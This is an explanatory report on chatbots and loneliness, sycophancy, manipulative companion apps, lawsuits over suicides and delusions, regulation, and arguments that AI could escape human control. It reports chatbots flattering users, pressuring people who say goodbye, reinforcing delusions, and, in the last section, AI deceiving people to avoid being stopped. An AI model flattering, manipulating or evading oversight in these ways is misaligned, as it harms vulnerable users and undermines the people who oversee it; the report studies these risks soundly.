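A chatbot could relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, for example by replying with attention and sympathy when someone describes a bad day. If so, people who get a chatbot should become less lonely than people who don't, and a sympathetic chatbot should help more than one that is merely useful. People with nobody else to talk to should gain the most.

A chatbot could also make people lonelier by displacing human contact. Time spent chatting leaves less time for friends, and someone who feels less lonely for the evening has less reason to call a friend. If chatbots have this effect, people who get one should see others less and grow lonelier over weeks or months, and people who give up AI should start seeing others more.

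A conversation with a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness within minutes, but the same person's friendships could still lapse over the following months. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect only the short-term relief.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates vary widely because surveys measure different things. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support in its February 2026 survey. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a survey with a broader question, in which more than a quarter of US adults used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports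 that 33% of 2,028 adults in Britain had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

Figures for teenagers differ even more. A survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion and more than half use one at least a few times a month. But only about 12% turn to AI for emotional support or advice (*About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). The first figure probably includes many who talk to invented characters for fun.

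Personal conversations are also a small share of general chatbot use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

### Relief over minutes and days

The best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, people talked for 15 minutes to different versions of a chatbot. A deliberately useless version had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly. A friendly, caring version reduced it most, by about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*. These results are what one would expect if people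 felt less lonely because they felt heard.

The researchers also ran a week-long experiment with about 1,100 people, who rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 every day (To Vima's *Can AI make us less lonely?*). Those who talked to a companion chatbot daily felt less lonely. Julian De Freitas, who led the research at Harvard Business School, told the Harvard Gazette that the effect was temporary.

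Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* reports a similar pattern among 1,447 British and American participants. People who found their AI companion attentive and non-judgmental felt more accepted, more valued and less lonely. However, this is a correlation, and people who already feel good about themselves may be quicker to find a chatbot attentive.

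### What happens over several weeks

Longer trials have mostly failed to find lasting relief. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, some texted another first-year student they didn't know, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by 9% among those who texted a student but by only 2% in both the chatbot and journaling groups, according to The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?*.

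Sam did improve students' moods, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students responded with less care to Sam than to a person. The researchers suggest that supporting someone else is part of what makes people feel less lonely. The student pairs had also met in person at the start, as Metko notes. A simpler explanation may be that they were looking forward to a real friendship on campus, which no chatbot could offer.

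In another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a commercial companion app, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Among the Replika users, those who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot's mind as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that Replika affected their dealings with family and friends more. Chatbots could therefore have more influence on people who badly want company, but these links are only correlations, since the trial didn't assign anyone to see Replika as human. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026).

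Kirk's team tested whether a warmer chatbot would do more good. The researchers altered a language model to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that acted eager for a relationship. The 2,028 British participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while a separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve emotional or social health. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, a decline that a one-day experiment would have missed. The warmer versions also left people sadder when conversations ended.

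The largest trial found that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to AI also became less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. They spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

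These results fit displacement, but the daily task could also explain them. People in the AI group had to discuss their personal lives every day, while the others had no such task. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might prolong brooding and leave someone less inclined to go out. A daily diary might do the same. The UBC trial had a journaling group, but its members wrote one sentence a day, which leaves little room for brooding.

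The harm may also be slight. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned to recruit enough people to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations, according to the registration of their trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. A change of that size would move someone of average loneliness past only about 2 in every 100 people. Such a large trial can therefore detect an effect that makes little difference to most participants.

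### Assigned use and chosen use

The press often cites a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The first version of the paper, released in March 2025, reported some small benefits of voice and small effects of topic. The revised abstract reports no significant effects of either.

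The trial found that people who chatted longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers assigned only the voice and topic. Participants decided how long to chat, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised experiment.

This correlation could arise because lonely people turn to the chatbot for company. Fang's team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for people who become lonelier during the study and chat more as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people all start with a loneliness score of 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 4. During the month, 50 of them go through a break-up that raises their score by one point, and they chat for twice as long as everyone else.

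| | 50 people with a break-up | 150 people without one |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chat | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Loneliness at the start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Loneliness at the end if the chatbot has no effect | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Loneliness at the end if each daily minute lowers it by 0.02 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Heavy users finish lonelier in both cases, even when the chatbot helps them. Adjusting for starting scores makes no difference, because everyone started with the same score. If researchers had instead randomly assigned how long people chatted, those who had break-ups would have been split about evenly between long and short chats.

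In the trial, people assigned to the engaging voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, about 40% longer than those assigned to text, but they did not end up significantly lonelier. This is weak evidence against the idea that longer use causes loneliness, because two extra minutes a day is a small change and the engaging voice may have had benefits that offset any harm from the extra use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

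Trials that assign people a chatbot can show what would happen if a doctor or university recommended chatbots to lonely people, but they show much less about people who become absorbed in one. A few minutes a day with a chatbot that a researcher picked is very different from spending every evening with an artificial partner. More than 70% of participants in the MIT trial had never used a companion chatbot.

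### Following people who chose a chatbot

Surveys of committed users include people that trials miss. A Stanford study of 1,131 Character.AI users found that heavy use was associated with low well-being among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, especially when they mainly wanted company (Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026)). Fewer than 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Some heavy users did well, particularly those who took pride in their use or found it meaningful.

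This study can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Users of companion apps are often lonely already. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% counted as lonely, far more than in comparable student groups.

Following people over time helps separate cause from effect, but not completely. Zhang's team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The links were weak. The second survey also measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so some people might have turned to chatbots because they had less human contact, for example after friends moved away.

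Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. The two results are compatible with a vicious circle in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but the researchers didn't find both links with either measure.

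### Taking AI away

Researchers can avoid much of the self-selection problem by randomly assigning some existing AI users to stop. Zhao's team did this with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other for one day. The 14-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely than the other group.

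These participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and 84% named productivity as their most frequent use. Some said that they had asked other people for help when they were without it. Chatbots may therefore displace human contact even when people don't use them as companions. For example, if someone asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, the two miss a conversation they might have had.

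The evidence is still fragile. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that the effect on loneliness was smaller than the trial was designed to detect, and that emotional state and general well-being did not change. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the least lonely members of the one-day group were more likely to drop out, the difference would look larger than it was. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have deliberately spent time with people to fill the gap.

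### Why the results seem to conflict

| Trial | Compared with | Length | Loneliness of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | No companion chatbot | 1 week | Lower |
| UBC | A one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | No different |
| UBC | Texting a fellow student | 2 weeks | Fell less |
| Zhao and colleagues | Giving up AI | 2 weeks | Higher |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
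| Fréget and colleagues | Usual habits | 4 weeks | Higher |

Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers ask. De Freitas's team had people rate their loneliness each day, whereas most of the longer trials used questionnaires about people's social lives in general. A pleasant conversation can change how someone feels that evening without giving them more company. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask right after a conversation, The Indian Express reports.

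The comparison group matters just as much. In the UBC trial, the chatbot did as well as a journal and worse than a fellow student, so the same result could support a headline that chatbots are harmless or that they are a poor substitute for people. The right comparison depends on what a person would otherwise do. A student in a hall of residence could talk to a neighbour, but a housebound person might only have the television.

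The trials give good evidence that chatbots briefly relieve loneliness, but little evidence that the relief accumulates. The case for lasting harm rests mainly on the French trial and the experiment in giving up AI. Both found that people who used AI more saw others less, so the claim that AI displaces time with other people is more believable than when it rested on correlations. But the trials don't support the claim that ordinary use makes most people much lonelier.

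### Who seems to gain and who seems to lose

Companion chatbots are most likely to help people who need comfort for a short time or have few alternatives. The Durham researchers think AI companions may help most when a particular event, such as moving to a new place, causes loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, says the chatbots might be valuable to isolated older adults.

Evidence on older people is encouraging but weak. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a University of Nebraska study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo voice assistant for three months. Their loneliness fell slightly, and it fell more for those whose device had a screen. One man used his to video-call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time, so some of the benefit came from easier contact with people. A New York pilot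 programme with nearly 1,000 older adults also reported less loneliness, but people who join such a programme also get attention from its staff.

People with few friends who use a chatbot mainly for company seem to be most at risk. They are also among the people a chatbot is supposed to help. The Stanford surveys don't show whether the chatbot made their lives worse or they turned to it because their lives were already bad. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign isolated people to a companion chatbot, regular contact with a volunteer, or neither, and follow them for at least a year. Averages can also hide rare, severe harm, such as suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

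### Lessons from social media

Psychologists had a similar dispute about the internet. In 1998 Robert Kraut, who also worked on both of the new studies by Zhang's and Zhao's teams, reported with colleagues that people in Pittsburgh who used the internet more during their first year or two online became lonelier and talked less with their families. When the researchers followed up with some of them a few years later, most of the negative effects had disappeared. People had grown used to the internet, and more of their friends and relatives were on it. The early harms of chatbots could also fade as people get used to them, but having more friends who use chatbots wouldn't make a chatbot better company.

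The later dispute over social media showed the limits of correlational evidence. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Some researchers found this reassuring, while others replied that an average across all technologies and teenagers could hide serious harm to some teenagers.

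Experiments gave clearer evidence about adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and they spent more time with friends and family. The experiment in giving up AI had a very similar design and also found a small benefit and more time with other people. After two decades of social media, the best-supported conclusion is that it makes the average adult user slightly worse off, but there is still much disagreement about its effect on teenagers. Research on companion chatbots is at a much earlier stage.

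None of the randomised chatbot trials described here lasted longer than four weeks or included children. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends, settle arguments and cope with rejection, and a chatbot that is always available and rarely objects gives them little practice. Nobody knows whether this leaves them with fewer friends as adults, because the first teenagers to grow up with such chatbots haven't reached adulthood.

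Effects on whole communities are even harder to measure. If someone stays at home with a chatbot, a friend who never uses AI may also lose an evening's company. A trial that surveys only chatbot users doesn't measure that loss. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could study such effects for Facebook because it reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived, compared with that of students at colleges that didn't have it yet. ChatGPT opened to the public in most countries on the same day, so researchers have no similar comparison group.

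## Flattery, dependence and harm to vulnerable users

Lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides and delusions often describe a chatbot that agreed with someone who badly needed to hear an objection. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and take their side at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### How training rewards agreement

Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it. According to an OpenAI description quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company turns a language model into a chatbot by first training it on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the scores reflect human preferences, often through a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would choose.

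People like to hear that they are right. In 2023, Anthropic researchers led by Mrinank Sharma analysed about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Training can turn a slight preference like this into a strong habit. In a common method, each answer gets a reward, and the difference in reward between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. Suppose people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time. The difference is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If training fully optimises the reward, it multiplies the model's odds of flattering by

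e^(difference in reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, so a model that used to flatter half the time would do so 98% of the time. Real training uses other rewards too, and some of them penalise flattery.

OpenAI upset that balance on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Some testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good,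 so it released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the chatbot's sycophancy clearly contradicted the company's written guidelines for its models. OpenAI therefore probably did not want a chatbot this sycophantic, although it chose to train on users' approval.

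When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI reported, based on its own measurements, that sycophantic replies had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Many users were unhappy with the change, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in the consumer app until 13 February 2026.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

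*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how flattery affects people in a quarrel. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the effect.

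Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on users' ratings, or judges a model by how often people return, will therefore tend to favour the version that gives worse advice.

The experiments measured what people intended to do after a conversation, and some may have apologised later anyway. And repairing a relationship isn't always wise, for example when the other person is abusive. But the effect appeared across a broad population, so it isn't limited to people who are unwell or know little about technology.

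### Design that keeps people talking

Companies can also use a chatbot's personality and features to prolong conversations. A companion can remember what someone said last week, send the first message of the day, or end every reply with a question. Some Character.AI characters wrote "Uhm" and stuttered to seem nervous, according to a court order quoted in Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. Many of these features also make a companion more pleasant to use, so it is hard to tell which are manipulative.

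A user's attempt to leave is a clearer test, because the user has said what they want. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play the user in conversations with six companion apps and say goodbye after the companion's fourth reply. They collected 200 responses to the goodbye from each app and found six kinds of manipulation. Some companions suggested that they would be hurt if the user left, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye.

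About 37% of goodbyes drew such a response in the five apps that used these tactics. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used them, so an app can offer company without manipulating people who want to leave. The study doesn't show whether the other companies designed these replies on purpose. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce a clingy reply without being instructed to, but a company that tests its product could notice and correct it.

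In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative goodbyes led people to send up to 14 times as many further messages as neutral ones did. The ratio is so large partly because few people keep writing after a neutral goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment. People also became more inclined to stop using the app, so companies that use these tactics could lose customers in the long run.

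### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. She also claimed that the relationship led him to withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that, according to court documents, he was messaging the chatbot just before he died.

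In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and did not accept constitutional free-speech protection for chatbot output as a reason to dismiss them. The parties settled in January 2026, as did those in four similar cases, and did not disclose the terms. No court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. The case also left unclear whether a chatbot is a product, which matters because makers of products can be liable for defective designs. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product.

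Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had isolated him from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company replied that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

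If that count is right, ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, yet the conversations continued. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but it did not concede that this had happened in Raine's case.

The Raine case has not produced a verdict. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered it handled together with about a dozen others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13). The order means only that the cases raise similar questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the first eight concern deaths, and that three of those who died were adults.

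On 14 October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and makes them dependent. Unlike experiments on users, internal documents could show whether OpenAI knew that flattery increased use and kept it for that reason.

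### Delusions that a chatbot reinforces

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. If someone tells a friend that the neighbours are spies, the friend will usually express doubt. A sycophantic chatbot may agree and suggest what the spies are after, and the user can come back the next day and cite that suggestion as new evidence.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had told him he wasn't crazy, that people he knew wanted him dead and that his mother was spying on him. His family says the deaths would not have happened without the chatbot. He had also gone through a divorce and struggled with alcohol, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's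 estate is suing in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed both cases to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Press reports and lawsuits often call such cases "AI psychosis", which isn't a recognised diagnosis. There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can respond badly to people with delusions. In a 2025 study led by Jared Moore at Stanford University, language models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, and the researchers thought sycophancy was the likely reason. It is much less clear how often chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed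 stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

Mental illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use, rather than result from it. Someone in the early stages of mania, for example, may stay up all night talking to a chatbot. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, such as radio and television, so delusions about chatbots could become more common without more people becoming delusional.

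### What 1.2 million users in distress can show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups may overlap.

The company cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change considerably. If its method wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of all users, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be errors.

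Even an accurate count wouldn't show that ChatGPT had caused the distress, since some people in any group this large are suicidal. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had been planning for five or six weeks, about 0.15% of adults would have been doing so in an average week. This matches OpenAI's figure partly by luck, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many would never tell a chatbot about such thoughts. But the comparison shows that OpenAI's figure could be this high even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide.

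Deaths are hard to interpret for the same reason. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT were harmless, and some would have used it shortly before. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, the roughly 720 additional deaths a year would go unnoticed in national statistics, so the base rate doesn't prove that chatbots are safe.

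To find out whether chatbots harm vulnerable users, researchers need to compare people who were at similar risk beforehand but had different contact with chatbots. Companies already show different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. If one version flattered less, a company could check whether fewer of the people who used that version later showed signs of crisis. The company would need health records, used with consent, to include people who stopped using the chatbot. Researchers could also compare the chat logs of people who died with those of living people who had similar psychiatric histories.

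A court instead considers whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. If a transcript shows that the chatbot discouraged that person from seeking help, this may be negligent even if most users come to no harm. But the court can't be certain from the transcript what the person would have done otherwise.

### When chatbots help

In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the chatbot Replika, 30 said, unprompted, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their accounts deserve as much weight as accounts of harm, though in both cases nobody knows what would have happened without the app.

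Ordinary chatbots are also fairly careful with the most dangerous questions. Researchers led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated as most dangerous, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The study tested single questions, whereas Raine's family alleges that things went wrong over months.

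The evidence for therapy chatbots is better. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to a waiting list or to use Therabot, a chatbot the researchers had trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, significantly more than in the waiting-list group.

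People on a waiting list get no attention and know they are missing out, so almost any treatment looks more effective than it is when compared with them. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. The trial is good evidence for a supervised chatbot built for therapy, but little evidence about a character on an entertainment app that calls itself a therapist. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 because one of its chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

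Supervision costs money, and so does proving to regulators that a product works. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot with some supporting trial evidence, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder said that regulators' requirements were difficult to meet and cited this as a reason for the closure. Many people who can't get a therapist will therefore turn to general chatbots.

### Rules for companion chatbots

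California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users, which includes referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take steps to prevent the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue.

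The law doesn't forbid chatbots from flattering users or putting emotional pressure on them when they say goodbye. Its reminders that the user is talking to a program may also do little for people who already know this, as Weizenbaum's secretary did when she confided in ELIZA.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, go further. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 banned emotional manipulation and forbade companions from obstructing users who want to leave. It also required services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. Such rules address the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found, but a service can follow them only by closely monitoring users' emotions in some of the most private conversations people have.

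Companies have set their own limits for minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, though the states suing it say some of its safeguards are easy to get around. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and on 2 December it announced the sale of its app to a new company, subject to a judge's approval. The buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but the buyer could change any that the law doesn't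 require.

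## How AI could end human life: the arguments and the forecasts

People who fear that AI will kill everyone worry about two dangers. People could use AI to kill on a vast scale, or AI systems could escape human control and cause the deaths themselves. Making AI more obedient would remove most of the second danger, but it wouldn't stop terrorists, who need AI that follows their instructions.

### Help with weapons

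Researchers measure AI's usefulness to an attacker as uplift, or how much it raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with other tools such as web search. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests. But much laboratory work depends on manual skill, so a test score doesn't show whether a beginner could do the work with a model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The virus in the trial isn't known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 76 people to have access to only the internet and 77 to have access to the leading language models as well, with safety filters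 off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group still got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

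So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Newer models may also help more, and a trained biologist would be better than a beginner at spotting a model's mistakes. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. The trial is good evidence that test scores overstated how much AI could help beginners in 2025, but it provides little evidence about how much today's models help skilled people.

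Developers' assessments give more cause for concern about skilled users. Companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. They usually set a lower threshold for help with known weapons than for help with new ones. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology in its system card, the level at which a model could help people with basic training create known threats.

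These are companies' judgements of their own products, and outsiders can't fully check them. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Anthropic and Google have both disclosed that people have tried to use their models to develop biological weapons.

### Why extinction is harder than mass killing

Even a weapon that killed billions of people might leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team looked for a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, starting from his hypothesis that nobody could describe one.

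The team found no plausible way to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. People are too spread out for the existing warheads to reach them all, and even a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive, but the team couldn't rule out that something would then kill them too. It also thought someone could, in principle, make the planet uninhabitable by releasing enough extremely powerful greenhouse gases. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change as an unlikely route to extinction, but it may be referring to ordinary warming.

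In all these scenarios, an AI system would have to have the goal of killing everyone, control important machinery, deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep working when few people were left to maintain it. A terrorist could not get all of that from a chatbot's advice, so extinction through misuse looks unlikely unless AI can also act largely by itself. The study gives no similar reason to think that a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people is unlikely.

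Critics reply, correctly, that the RAND team could consider only methods it could think of, and that a more capable system might find others. The same objection would apply however many methods the team had examined. The study gives reason to think extinction by known methods is less likely, but it offers no evidence about unknown ones.

### How people could lose control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most careful versions of the argument that AI could escape human control. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The general argument has five steps.

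**Companies build very capable systems.** These would outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy, hacking and persuasion. A computer can fill a warehouse and use far more electricity than a human brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts.

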